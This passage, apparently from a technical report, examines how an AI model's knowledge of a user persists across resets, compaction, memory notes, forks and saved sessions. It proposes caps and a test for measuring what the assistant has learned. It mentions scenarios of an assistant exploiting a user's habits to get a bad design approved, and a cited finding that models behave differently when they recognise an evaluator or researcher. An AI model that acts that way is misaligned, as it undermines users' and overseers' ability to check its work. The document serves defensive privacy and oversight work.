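When a model gets better at using long histories, the improvement also applies to messages already in the conversation. Suppose a firm sets a long episode because today's model makes poor use of old messages, and eight months in, the provider replaces it with a model that uses them better. If the firm carries the conversation over, the new model starts with all eight months in its window, including the rare habits and single remarks that the old model overlooked.

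## What really ends an episode

An episode lasts as long as anything from it can still affect the system's outputs, wherever it is stored. Closing a chat, opening a new one or moving to a newer model may therefore not end it. The test is whether a different history would change the assistant's replies. For example, the episode has ended if the assistant would answer the engineer's first message after the reset the same way, apart from random variation in wording, had it spent the past ten months with one of her colleagues instead.

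Let H be the history before the boundary, X what she sends after it and Y the reply. The episode has ended if

P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X)

for every possible H. She remembers the old episode herself and may repeat parts of it, but those repetitions belong to X and count as new evidence. If the episode has not ended, let S be everything the system carries across the boundary, such as a summary, a file or a copy of the transcript. Any influence from H has to pass through S, so

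I(Q; S) ≤ I(Q; H),

where Q is again her next decision. What the system knows about her after the boundary therefore depends on how many bits S holds about her, which can be many even when S is short.

### New conversations and full windows

In a new conversation with nothing carried over, S is empty. The assistant starts with only its weights and the developer's standing instructions, which are the same for every user.

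Real products seldom start this empty. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, loads saved notes into the window before the user types anything. Some chat products also have a memory feature tied to the user's account, and a reset has to clear both that memory and any cache of earlier replies.

A conversation may also outgrow its window, and the simplest remedy is to drop the oldest messages. With a 128,000-token window and 700-token exchanges, the assistant always has the last 183 exchanges. On the growth curve with k = 20, those exchanges explain 90% of the variance in a steady trait for as long as she keeps writing. If the firm instead reset the assistant after every 183 exchanges, the share would climb from zero to 90% in each episode and average 75%.

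Dropping old messages removes a remark the user made once, long ago, but the remark's influence can remain. If she complained about welds in January, the assistant may have drawn bolted brackets ever since. Those drawings are still in the window after the complaint is gone, and each one makes the next bolted bracket more likely.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a more selective way to make room, which clears old tool results, such as file contents, once the conversation passes a threshold. An earlier version started at 100,000 input tokens by default, removing the oldest results first and keeping the three most recent. For an agent, this clears most of the window but keeps everything the engineer typed. It removes any of her emails that the agent opened, but not what the agent wrote about them in its replies.

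### How compaction works

Compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary so that the work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that runs automatically when a developer's program calls the model. When the server counts more input tokens in a request than a set threshold, the model writes a summary of the conversation, the server stores it in a special block, and the model continues its reply from there. On later requests, the server drops everything before the block.

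The default trigger is 150,000 tokens, and a developer can't set it below 50,000. At 700 tokens an exchange, the engineer reaches the default after about eleven working days, so the assistant would summarise its conversation with her more than twenty times a year. An agent that uses 50,700 tokens per task reaches the default during its third task.

The default prompt calls for a summary that may replace the raw history and should let the model continue the task. The summary should include "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt doesn't mention the user. An older prompt, now deprecated, listed the user's preferences, her style requirements and any promises made to her among the things to preserve. Developers can replace the default prompt entirely.

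Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a version in which the developer's program decides when to request a summary. This version can run in the background while the conversation continues, keep the most recent turns word for word, and compact a conversation that already begins with a summary.

Claude Code automatically compacts the conversation into a summary as its context window fills, and Anthropic states that a full window doesn't end the session. It can also compact a conversation that the user has left idle, so a weekend away doesn't reset it either. After writing the summary, Claude Code re-reads up to five of the session's most recently modified files and reloads most of what it loaded at the start. The user can say what the summary should focus on. To drop the conversation altogether, she has to use a separate command, which Anthropic suggests when she switches to unrelated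 work.

OpenAI lets developers compact a context window when it reaches a threshold (200,000 tokens in its examples), with an explicit trigger, or through a separate service that takes a full window and returns a compacted one. The compacted window contains an encrypted item that carries forward the important state and reasoning, and may also retain some earlier messages. OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable."

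A firm that wants to know what its assistant has kept can read Anthropic's summaries, which are ordinary text, and find the sentence about which joints the engineer prefers. It can't read OpenAI's encrypted item, so the only safe assumption is that the item holds whatever the conversation revealed about her.

### Why a summary becomes a profile

A model that writes a summary has to guess which information will be needed later. If an item takes ℓ tokens to write down and has a probability q of being needed in each later exchange, the most useful summary of limited length keeps the items with the highest q/ℓ. The engineer's dislike of welds takes perhaps 10 tokens and is relevant to one exchange in five, which gives 0.02. The mesh data from last Tuesday's bracket takes 50,000 tokens and is relevant to one exchange in a hundred, which gives 0.0000002, a hundred thousand times less. These numbers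 are invented, but stable facts about a person are usually short and stay relevant, so a good summary will tend to include them even if the prompt doesn't mention them.

Such a summary can also lose very little. On the growth curve, the average reading and n together contain everything that n exchanges reveal about a steady trait T. A line such as "prefers a safety factor of about 2.3, judging by 200 designs" supports as good an estimate of that trait as the 140,000 tokens of conversation behind it. In the earlier example, the assistant's typical error after 200 exchanges was 0.15, and rounding its estimate to the nearest tenth raises that only to 0.153. Even a summary that records only whether she is more or less cautious than the average engineer keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the variance that the full history explained.

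In practice, a model may not record in its summaries how much evidence lies behind an impression, and it will then give new evidence too much or too little weight. But if the summaries include both an estimate and its weight, the assistant's knowledge keeps growing long after the conversation has outgrown the window. The table shows where the agent that fills a million-token window every working day stands after a year of 5,000 tasks, with k = 20.

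| What happens when the window fills | Exchanges that inform the estimate | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| The firm resets the agent | 0 to 20 | 0 to 0.50 |
| The provider drops the oldest messages | about 20 | 0.50 |
| The provider drops only old program output | about 1,400 | 0.986 |
| The model compacts and passes on its estimate | 5,000 | 0.996 |

*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), a worked example from Anthropic, prints the summaries a Claude model wrote while handling five customer-support tickets. The first summary contained two customers' names, one customer's tracking number and the two products confused in a shipping mistake. The second still included both names, the type of problem and the team responsible, but not the tracking number or the products. This was one run, with the threshold set very low for the demonstration, and the details were about customers,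 not the model's user. Even so, they disappeared in the order we would expect from q/ℓ.

The bullet-point summaries in Park and colleagues' interview study, which kept most of the benefit of the full transcripts, point the same way.

### A companion history that went through compaction

RealCompanion contains a larger case, the 621,374-token history of its second-heaviest user, U09. Behnam and colleagues had agent systems write a profile of each user as well as a persona. The profile consists mostly of facts the user had stated. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents had million-token windows, but on U09 their contexts came close enough to the limit to compact automatically. Of these agents, 23 of the 27 that worked on the persona and 4 of the 6 that worked on the profile answered from summaries of 17,000 to 38,000 tokens, 16 to 37 times shorter than the history. GPT-5.6 Sol had the whole history in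 every request.

The scores below range from 0 to 1 and combine how much of the reference description a system recovered with how much of the system's description the reference supported. U06 and U08 have histories short enough for both systems to read in full.

| User | What the Claude agents answered from | Profile: Claude | Profile: GPT | Persona: Claude | Persona: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
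| U06 | Full history | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| U08 | Full history | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| U09 | Mostly summaries | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Claude worked mostly from summaries and scored slightly higher than GPT on the profile but lower on the persona. Because the models differ, the comparison can't isolate the effect of compaction. Claude trailed by 0.08 on U09's persona, but it led by at least that much on U06's, where neither system compacted anything.

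The scoring is also lenient towards summaries. A profile gets full credit for a category of facts, such as work or family, once it contains one fact from that category. A summary with one fact in each of the sixteen categories would therefore match the entire history on that part of the score. The persona scores are too harsh on long histories, because the reference personas have gaps.

Another reason to be careful about applying the result to an engineering assistant is that the Claude agents were already working on a description of U09 when they compacted, so their summaries would naturally have focused on the person. The engineering assistant's summary would contain more about brackets. The evidence is consistent with a general description of a person surviving a large reduction in length, but it is weak and can't show how many finer details were lost.

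### Handovers, notes and copies

Some firms start a fresh instance of the model and give it a summary of the previous instance's work. The new instance then has the same information that compaction would have left in the old window, so the episode continues even though everything else in the system is new. A handover that covers only the state of the work can include much less about the engineer, and a firm may deliberately allow that much. The results of a delegated task need the same scrutiny. In Claude Code, a subagent can do research in its own window and return only a summary, and anything that summary reveals about the user enters the main conversation.

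Notes that a model writes for itself are harder to notice, because they stay outside the window until the model reads them. Inspect, a model-testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, starts compaction by default when the window is 90% full. If the model has a memory tool and is about to write its own summary, Inspect first prompts it to save content to memory, so some of what the summary omits may survive in a file.

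Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Decoupling Memory from Context*, measured how much such notes can change the performance of a model whose weights stay fixed. Their system, GraphMemory, writes short lessons after each problem and links related lessons. On a set of financial formula problems, the notes raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on unseen questions from 0.69 to 0.84, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.70 to 0.81. On a second financial task, Qwen improved from 0.72 to 0.77 and Haiku did not improve.

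For each question, GraphMemory gives the model at most K notes of at most B tokens each, so the model never reads more than K × B tokens of notes, however many are stored. These notes were about finance, but the same mechanism could store lessons about one engineer. A few hundred tokens of well-chosen notes may draw on a year of exchanges, so a short prompt is poor evidence of a short episode.

Taken strictly, the rule also covers the work itself. If the engineer reopens a bracket that she and the assistant designed last month, the drawing shows what safety margin she accepted. A firm can't delete its drawings at every reset, so it has to judge how much each file reveals about her. A drawing reveals something about her margins but almost nothing about which parts of a report she skips, and an assistant that had never worked with her could learn the same things from it.

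Saved sessions carry over far more. A session in Anthropic's agent toolkit is the full history of prompts, results and replies. According to Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, the toolkit saves this history to disk automatically, and a user who resumes the session gets an agent with all its earlier context. The engineer could close a conversation in March and resume it in November where she left off, provided the file still exists.

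Copies make deletion harder. A user can fork a session, which starts a new session from a copy of the old history. Developers can mirror transcripts to shared storage, which Anthropic suggests for resuming work on another machine. If the firm deletes the original, the forks and mirrors remain. Anthropic has turned on fork mode by default in interactive Claude Code sessions, and Claude can now request a subagent that inherits the full conversation.

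The history may not pass through the firm's own computers. With OpenAI, a developer can send only the new message and the identifier of an earlier response, and OpenAI supplies the stored history. The firm's log would contain a series of short requests, although each reply could depend on everything before it.

### Checking where a system's episodes end

A firm can work through these questions before it relies on a reset.

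1. What does the model receive before the user's first message? Capture the complete input for two users who send the same first message after a reset, and compare them. Anything that differs has come across the boundary. In Claude Code, a command shows which saved notes have loaded.
2. What happens when the window fills? The system may stop, drop old messages, clear program output or compact. Find the token count that triggers this, and check whether the system also compacts idle conversations.
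3. Can someone at the firm read the summary? If it is encrypted, assume that it contains everything the conversation revealed about the user.
4. Where can the model write? List every file, database and tool that it can write to and later read. Compare their contents before and after a week of ordinary use.
5. Do requests point to anything stored elsewhere? Look for identifiers of earlier responses, search indexes over old chats and account-level memory. The comparison in the first question will miss these if the provider adds their contents on its own servers.
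6. How many copies of the transcript exist? Count forks, mirrors and backups as well as the original, and check that the reset deletes them or puts them out of the model's reach.
7. Who can undo the reset? A user who can resume an old session can restart an episode that the firm thought was over, and so can an agent that can open old transcripts.

The current episode began the last time none of these routes held any information about the user, which may have been the day the firm installed the assistant.

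## Setting the limit and continuing long work across it

A firm can use the growth curve to set a cap on episode length. If the assistant may explain at most a share s of the variance in one of its user's traits, an episode can hold at most

n = k × s / (1 − s)

exchanges, where k is the number it needs to explain half. The table gives the result for k = 20, taking 500 tokens as a round figure for a short question and its answer.

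| Largest share of variance allowed | Exchanges per episode | Tokens per episode | The engineer's working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 2,500 | ¼ |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 90,000 | 9 |

Even the longest of these episodes fills less than a tenth of a million-token window, so the firm has to do its own counting.

The cap on episode length is proportional to k, so an error in k changes the cap by the same proportion. In the earlier example, a measured share of 25–35% after 10 exchanges put k between 19 and 30. A cautious firm would use 19 and measure again whenever the provider changes the model, because a model that uses its history better needs fewer exchanges to learn the same amount about the user.

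If tests at two episode lengths show that the share levels off at a ceiling c, the cap becomes

n = k × s × c / (c − s).

With k = 20 and a ceiling of 0.7, the firm can allow 35 exchanges instead of 20 if it tolerates a share of 0.5. If it tolerates a share of 0.7 or more, that trait needs no cap.

### Several traits at once

Each trait has its own k and therefore its own cap, and the smallest cap sets the episode's maximum length. Using the same s for every trait can make episodes absurdly short. If two messages are enough to explain half the variance in the engineer's writing style, a uniform s of 0.5 ends every episode after two exchanges. It makes more sense to set s for each trait according to what an assistant could do with the knowledge. The values below are invented.

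| Trait | k | Share allowed | Cap in exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 2 | any | none |
| Preferred safety margin | 20 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Skipping the load tables | 1,000 | 0.05 | 53 |
| A preference she states outright | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The safety margin sets the limit here. Caps on episode length stop working in the last row because a single plain sentence explains 91% of the variance, and no episode is shorter than one exchange. Only removing that sentence would keep the assistant from learning the preference.

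At twenty exchanges a day, the engineer's firm can choose between resets at convenient times.

| Reset | Exchanges | Safety margin explained (k = 20) | Rare habit explained (k = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every evening | 20 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Every Friday | 100 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Every four weeks | 400 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Never, for a year | 5,000 | 0.996 | 0.83 |

If the firm worries about the assistant finding the lowest margin she will approve, it should reset every evening, though the assistant would still have half the variance. If it worries only about habits that could help a bad design get past her, resetting once a week is defensible.

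### What to count

The formula counts exchanges, which are easy to log and explain to users but vary widely in size. If the engineer pastes a year of her diary into her first message, the log shows one exchange. The rough fit to the interview study put the halfway point at about 600 words of a person talking about themselves, which is a page or two of a diary. Ordinary messages contain far less. In the real coding sessions that Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) collected for *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, developers typically took eight turns and wrote a median of 58 words in total, so one diary page can contain as many words as ten sessions.

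A limit on the tokens the user wrote would account for the diary. At 100 tokens a request, a cap of 20 exchanges becomes 2,000 tokens, and the firm should count her emails and notes toward the same cap when an agent opens them. A token count misses short answers that confirm a guess. If the assistant writes "since you usually want 2.5" and she replies "yes", she has confirmed an exact value in one word.

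Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured this effect in simulated conversations. A language model played 300 users, each with 24 attributes such as age, income and housing, taken from US census records. Each user had 80 sessions with a support assistant that either read summaries of earlier sessions or started every session fresh. Both versions saved summaries, and a model then guessed the attributes from the whole record. The users of the assistant that read its summaries wrote fewer words, yet by the later sessions their records revealed more about them with all four models tested. They disclosed an exact value 6.4 times per 1,000 words, versus 4.4 for the others. The assistant kept mentioning or presupposing what it had gathered, and users confirmed it or did not correct it.

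The study covers demographic facts, and most of its users were simulated. But in a pilot with eight people, every participant revealed more new attributes when the assistant could read its summaries. Although an assistant's replies contain no new information about its user, they can lead her to reveal more in her next message.

Total tokens are the easiest unit for a provider to enforce, but they are a poor measure of what the model has learned about the engineer, because the agent's files and program output count towards the cap as much as the engineer's own words.

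A limit on elapsed time suits people's routines, because an overnight reset interrupts nobody. But the number of messages in an episode would then depend on how much each person talks. Among the ten RealCompanion users, a one-day episode would hold about three messages for the lightest user and 110 for the heaviest.

Ending the episode when a task ends inconveniences the user least, since she no longer needs the details. But a task can take one exchange, like checking a bracket, or months, like designing a bridge, and people change subjects without announcing it. A change of subject does not by itself clear earlier information. *PrivDrift* (2026) tested this on three models with long windows, using 1,000 dialogues for each. The user disclosed a secret, several unrelated turns followed, and later messages tried to extract it. The models leaked the secret in 38.7–54.6% of dialogues, and leaked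 email addresses and phone numbers much more often than credit card numbers.

A firm could instead try to track what the episode has revealed. *CAMP* (2026) describes a filter that follows personal details across a whole session, because details that are harmless separately can identify someone when combined. In four invented conversations, a filter that checked each message separately let through three to six kinds of personal detail, while the session-wide filter let through none. This works for names and dates, but nobody has a comparable way to track how cautious someone is.

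For the engineering assistant, a workable rule is to end the episode after 20 exchanges, after 2,000 tokens of text by or about the user, or at the end of the day, whichever comes first. A document longer than the token limit gets its own episode, followed by a reset.

### Microsoft's limit on Bing Chat

Microsoft introduced the best-known cap on conversation length to address a different problem, poor replies in long sessions with the chat mode it launched for its search engine Bing in February 2023. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies that did not fit its intended tone. The company suspected that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering.

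Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. It told testers that the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. At the end of each session the user had to clear the context "so the model won't get confused."

Users objected, and the limit soon rose. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* covers the first increase, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) covers the later ones. The last column below shows how much of a trait with k = 20 a model could explain by the end of a session.

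| Date | Turns per session | Turns per day | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 5 | 50 | 0.20 |
| First increase | 6 | 60 | 0.23 |
| Mid-March 2023 | 20 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 1 June 2023 | 30 | 300 | 0.60 |

The original limit would have been a fairly strict cap on what the AI could learn about a user, but Microsoft did not present it as one. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists the limit under "Limiting conversational drift" and does not mention it in the separate privacy section. According to the release notes for the June increase, Microsoft let people continue old conversations that had reached the earlier limit. The reset therefore mattered little, since the limit restricted only the length of each sitting.

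Microsoft added a counter below each reply to show users how many turns were left. This is worth copying because it gives an engineer time to save what she needs before the reset.

### What a reset costs

In *Measure Learning at Steady State*, Bajaj (2026) had an agent answer 174 analyst questions about one Formula 1 database, always in the same order. Bajaj compared starting a new chat for every question, keeping one chat throughout, and keeping one chat but compacting it into a summary whenever it passed 25,000 tokens. Bajaj counted correct answers and the queries the agent ran to explore the database.

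| Model and method | Correct answers | Queries per question | Context at the end (tokens) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, new chat each time (three runs) | 65–67 (37–39%) | 4.4–4.8 | a few thousand | $4.47–4.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one chat | 74 (43%) | 1.07 | 95,000 | $9.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, compaction | 71 (41%) | 1.14 | 26,000 | $12.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, new chat each time | 63 (36%) | 3.76 | a few thousand | $3.63 |
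| GPT-5.6 Terra, one chat | 87 (50%) | 1.17 | 103,000 | $11.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, compaction | 81 (47%) | 1.16 | 29,000 | $14.21 |

Resetting after every question lowered Terra's accuracy by 14 percentage points and Luna's by about 5. Both models also had to explore the database again each time, but resetting saved money because the agent never had to reread a long transcript. Compaction kept most of the accuracy but was the most expensive method. Bajaj says this is because each new summary invalidates the cache and writing the summaries takes extra model calls.

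These results come from one database, and only Luna's new-chat condition had repeat runs, so Luna's small gain in accuracy could be partly luck. They also describe the most extreme cap possible, an episode of one exchange. With one chat, Luna was down to about one query per question by the second question. If each new episode took five queries on its first question and one on every question after that, resetting every 20 questions would average 1.2 queries per question, barely more than the 1.07 for a chat that never ended. Bajaj did not test this, and accuracy may recover more slowly after a reset than the number of queries does. For Terra, the lead of one chat over new chats was largest near the end, when it got 19 of the last 40 questions right with one chat and 9 with new ones.

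The agent needed to learn the layout of a database, which is the same for every analyst. If an agent can learn such shared knowledge in one or two exchanges but needs twenty or more to learn a user's preferences, a cap set between those two points can preserve most of the shared knowledge.

Much of what the engineer would have to repeat each morning is also information about her firm, such as its preferred supplier, its house style and which client hates jargon. The firm can put these facts in a standing brief that every engineer's assistant reads at the start of an episode. Because the brief is identical for all forty engineers, it can't help the assistant tell one from another.

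### Splitting the work into separate tasks

Users can also split a long project into a series of short ones. The engineer divides a footbridge project into load cases, brackets, drawings and a report, writes a brief for each, and gives each brief to a fresh assistant. Each episode then contains at most a few exchanges with her.

The briefs reveal whatever she puts in them, and a system with access to all the separate conversations can combine what they reveal. Pham and colleagues tested how easily someone could link conversations by the same person. They turned the user's own words in each conversation into a list of numbers that represents their content, then matched new conversations to the most similar old ones from known users. They had removed file paths, web addresses and usernames from the coding sessions. When the old conversations were recent, they correctly linked at least one new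 conversation to its author for 50–75% of the developers, while wrongly matching no more than 10% of people who were not in the records. Among users of a general chatbot, who were far more numerous, the share correctly linked was up to about 10%.

The coding result comes from about 30 developers, and some of the matches may reflect a recurring project more than a personal style, though the effect for a firm is the same. Splitting the work limits what the assistant knows only if it can't search old transcripts. If an agent splits the work, writing the briefs and reading the results, its own episode still lasts as long as the project.

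Bajaj's new-chat results give an idea of how much quality drops when a task depends on findings from earlier tasks. A fresh assistant may also reopen a question that the engineer settled last week, unless the brief includes the decision and the reason for it.

### Carrying only the state of the task

A reset loses less if a record of the work survives it, and that record can be short. GraphMemory, the note-taking system by Farhat and colleagues that raised accuracy on financial problems, gives the model at most 12 notes and 2,500 tokens per question. Farhat and colleagues compared it with ACE, which gives the model its entire collection of lessons every time.

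| Task and model | GraphMemory accuracy | ACE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Financial formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Financial formulas, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Labelling financial figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

GraphMemory used 79–92% fewer tokens on the test questions but took about 1.8 times as long to answer each one because it had to search its notes first. Reading only a small, relevant part of the record lowered accuracy by at most four points. These are preliminary results from two related tasks.

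A limit of 2,500 tokens does little to protect the user, because a profile fits in far fewer. A form with fixed choices gives a real bound. If the record S has f fields with m options each, it can carry at most

f × log₂ m

bits, whatever the assistant writes in it. Ten fields with eight options allow 30 bits, and most of those would describe the bracket. One free-text field for "other remarks" removes the bound.

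Even legitimate fields in a task record, such as the safety factor, reveal something about the engineer. *InferPriv* (2026) studies how an assistant's choices can similarly reveal facts it never states, as when it books a vegetarian meal for someone. A single record gives the next assistant one reading of the engineer's preference, but a folder of 200 finished records gives it 200 readings, so it can learn more about her with each record, as it would over one long context. Assistants should therefore lose access to a record when the task it covers ends.

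Stricter filtering harms the work more. *PlanTwin* (2026) sends a remote model only an abstract description of each task and sets a budget for how much it may disclose about each object. Over 58 tasks in a row, the budgets ran out. The average quality score hardly changed, from 0.773 to 0.767, but it fell from 0.753 to 0.520 on coding tasks, which, like long engineering projects, kept returning to the same objects.

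Kaneko and colleagues tried removing personal attributes from each summary before storing it. The assistant's replies stayed nearly as helpful but lost most of the consistency with earlier sessions that the summaries had added. Telling the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm personal attributes worked better. The record then revealed about as much as that of an assistant that never read its summaries, and most of the gain in quality remained. Because the instruction slows the flow of new information from the user but doesn't remove what the summaries already contain, it can supplement a reset but can't replace one.

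### Rewriting requests before the assistant sees them

Another approach puts a small program between the engineer and the assistant to remove her style and any personal detail from each request. *P2Skill* (2026), for instance, uses an instruction that replaces a person's name with a role, such as "my manager", and a company's name with a type of company. The assistant's answers are then equally general, so the program has to restore the details they need.

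Rewriting works well on explicit identifiers. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) compared eight privacy techniques on invented requests. The best practical combination handled some requests on the user's device, and redacted and rephrased the rest. It leaked 0.6% of personal identifiers, but leakage was 43.6% when the requests implied who someone was without naming them.

Changing the style achieved even less in the study by Pham and colleagues. One tool rewrote every message in a formal register and the active voice, and another replaced names with placeholders and removed emoji, signatures and catchphrases. Neither tool made much difference to how many authors the researchers could identify. The measure is strict, since one linked conversation counts as a failure however many others stay anonymous. But the finding agrees with the interview study, where the content of people's answers mattered much more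 than the wording.

*Ask Without Telling* (2026) goes further and disguises the task itself. A model on the user's own computer turns the request into abstract mathematics, then into a story about something else, and later translates the advice back. The story is necessary because the mathematics alone can still contain recognisable signs of the original task. A question about a bracket could become one about shelving, but every disguise would have to preserve the ratio between the part's strength and its load, which is the engineer's safety margin, or the answer would be wrong.

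The rewriting program has the same problem as the assistant. If it deletes each message after processing it, it can't detect when harmless details add up to something revealing. If it keeps the messages, it builds up its own knowledge of the user over a long episode. A firm can keep such a program simple and local, but if it gives the program a memory, it also has to decide when that memory is erased.

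Rewriting also makes the assistant less useful. When Kaneko and colleagues anonymised what users wrote, the record revealed far less about the users, but the summaries lost nearly all of their benefit to consistency.

### Mixing several people's requests

If several engineers share one assistant, an episode can be long while each of them contributes only a little. Suppose m engineers send equal numbers of unsigned requests, n in all. If the assistant can't tell them apart, the best it can do is learn the team's average, which explains a share

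R = (1/m) × n / (n + m × k)

of the variance in any one member's trait. With five engineers, 100 exchanges and k = 20, that is 10%, and it can never exceed 20% however long the episode runs. If the assistant can sort the requests perfectly, it has 20 from each engineer and explains 50%, the same as in a private episode of 20 exchanges.

Real models would fall somewhere in between. Pham and colleagues also grouped anonymous conversations by author without a list of known users. Their groupings of the coding sessions scored about 0.45–0.6, where 1 is perfect, while simple baselines such as random groups scored 0.1–0.3. Because a team whose members work on different projects would be easy to sort, the firm should calculate the cap as if the sorting were perfect, counting each engineer's exchanges separately.

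Mixing colleagues' entries creates a new risk that one person will see another's. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which a shared memory returned one user's entries to another. Keeping separate stores or checking who owns each entry prevented this, but also lets the system identify whose entries are whose. Mixing may also make answers worse, because a window with five people's safety factors contains many similar, conflicting statements, which lead models to pick the wrong one.

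Decoys can give some of the same protection without colleagues. *SharedRequest* (2026) hides each request among altered versions of it and spreads the extra cost over a large batch of users. When many requests were alike, this was up to 5.6 times cheaper than working without batching. The engineer could ask for the same bracket at factors of 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 and discard three of the designs. She would have to use the same four factors every time, because if the decoys changed, the factor that kept recurring would reveal her real preference.

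The method depends on the user deciding what is private and supplying the alternatives, so it can't hide a habit that she doesn't know she has. It also fails as soon as she asks the assistant to change the design she kept.

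## Testing whether the reset still limits anything

A cap on episode length depends on an estimate of k, which a model update can make outdated, and a forgotten notes file can let an old episode continue past the reset. The firm therefore has to measure what information its assistant has about its engineers before relying on a cap, and again after each update.

### One request, three histories

The test sends the assistant the same request several times and changes only the text before it. The request should leave open choices that engineers make differently. For example, "design a bracket for this load and summarise it for review" leaves the joint, the safety margin and the length of the summary to the assistant.

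1. Measure each engineer's traits without the assistant, for instance by having her choose between pairs of designs on paper.
2. Send the request in a fresh episode with no history.
3. Send it after the engineer's own history.
4. Send it after the history of a colleague who does the same kind of work, cut to the same number of tokens.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with histories of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, at the firm's planned cap, and with a full window.
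6. Run each combination several times, because replies vary at random.

A long input can change the assistant's replies whoever wrote it. The assistant may learn from it how engineers at the firm usually work, or the input may just make the model perform worse. Comparing the engineer's own history with no history mixes these effects with knowledge of her, so the test also uses the colleague's history to separate them.

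The growth curve shows how to separate them. As before, V is the variance of a trait across engineers and R is the share of it that the assistant explains. Assume that the assistant treats any history as the current user's and that the two colleagues' traits are independent. With her own history, its expected squared error is V − R × V. With her colleague's history, its estimate varies by R × V for reasons that have nothing to do with her, so the error is V + R × V. If any engineer's history also lowers the error by an amount G, both figures fall by G, and

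R × V = (error with colleague's history − error with own history) / 2,

G = error with no history − average of the other two errors.

Suppose the errors are 1.0 V with no history, 0.5 V with her own and 0.9 V with her colleague's. Knowledge of her then accounts for 0.4 V of the reduction, and reading any engineer's history accounts for the other 0.1 V. Without the colleague's history, the firm would have attributed the whole 0.5 V reduction to knowledge of her. If the two have similar tastes, the method counts what they share as part of the gain from reading any engineer's history and underestimates what the assistant knows about her.

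The table gives the errors to expect at each length if k = 20, an exchange takes 700 tokens and G is zero.

| History (tokens) | Exchanges | Error with own history | Error with colleague's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.93 V | 1.07 V |
| 10,000 | 14 | 0.58 V | 1.42 V |
| 100,000 | 143 | 0.12 V | 1.88 V |
| 1,000,000 | 1,430 | 0.01 V | 1.99 V |

Everything else in the model's input has to stay the same. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports that agent programs such as Claude Code put the user's email address in the context, and that models can identify some authors from writing style alone. It also reports that when the inferred user is a recognised AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report lower confidence about their own behaviour, though the effects vary between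 models and between people. A firm should still run the test from ordinary accounts, because an assistant that recognises its evaluator may behave differently than it does with other users.

The test also needs a sensitivity check. The firm can add a run in which one sentence in the context states the engineer's preferences outright. If the measurements below don't detect knowledge of those preferences in this run, a result of "no knowledge" from the other runs is uninformative.

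Testing the longest histories is difficult. The firm has to keep full transcripts that a reset would normally delete, so it needs volunteers and a store that the assistant can't read. Few people will have a million tokens of history. The 38 students in the study by Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, averaged 34,416 tokens in two weeks of use. Cost is another difficulty. At Claude Opus 5.5's listed price of $4 per million tokens, one request to each of 700 full million-token windows costs $2,800.

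### Recovering the user's traits from the answers

For the first measurement, a judge, either a person or another model, reads the assistant's replies without seeing the history and guesses the traits of the person who sent the request. The judge might have to say whether the engineer is more or less cautious than the median, which a random guess would get right half the time. The judge's accuracy when the assistant had her own history, minus its accuracy when the assistant had no history, shows how much of what the assistant has learned reaches its replies.

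*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of recovery works even without access to the user's records. The paper studies recovery as a privacy attack, but two of its rules also make a judge more reliable. A choice counts as evidence only if the request left it open, so a bolted joint is not evidence when the request specified bolts. A trait must also appear in different kinds of task, since the task itself may explain a single choice. The paper cites an earlier test in which replacing a history with a summary of key facts reduced word-for-word extraction of planted strings by 64–76% but preserved nearly all the recall needed for personalisation. Checking whether the assistant can repeat old messages is therefore a poor substitute for judging its choices.

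Raw accuracy is hard to interpret by itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read such scores between a floor, which simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from all the available information:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the judge's accuracy with no history, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a good analyst who reads the engineer's history directly. If these are 60% and 80%, a score of 70% means that the replies reveal half of what the history could reveal about her.

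Both limits can change with the length and content of the history. Garg trained small transformers on a statistical problem and tested them on a different kind of data. A score for how well their internal states predicted a target quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling on that score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the ceiling recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score alone does not show that the models did worse. A firm that compares scores at different episode lengths should therefore measure the ceiling again at each length.

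### How many engineers the test needs

Suppose the judge is right about 60% of engineers with no history and 70% with their own. The number of engineers needed in each group to detect such a difference is about

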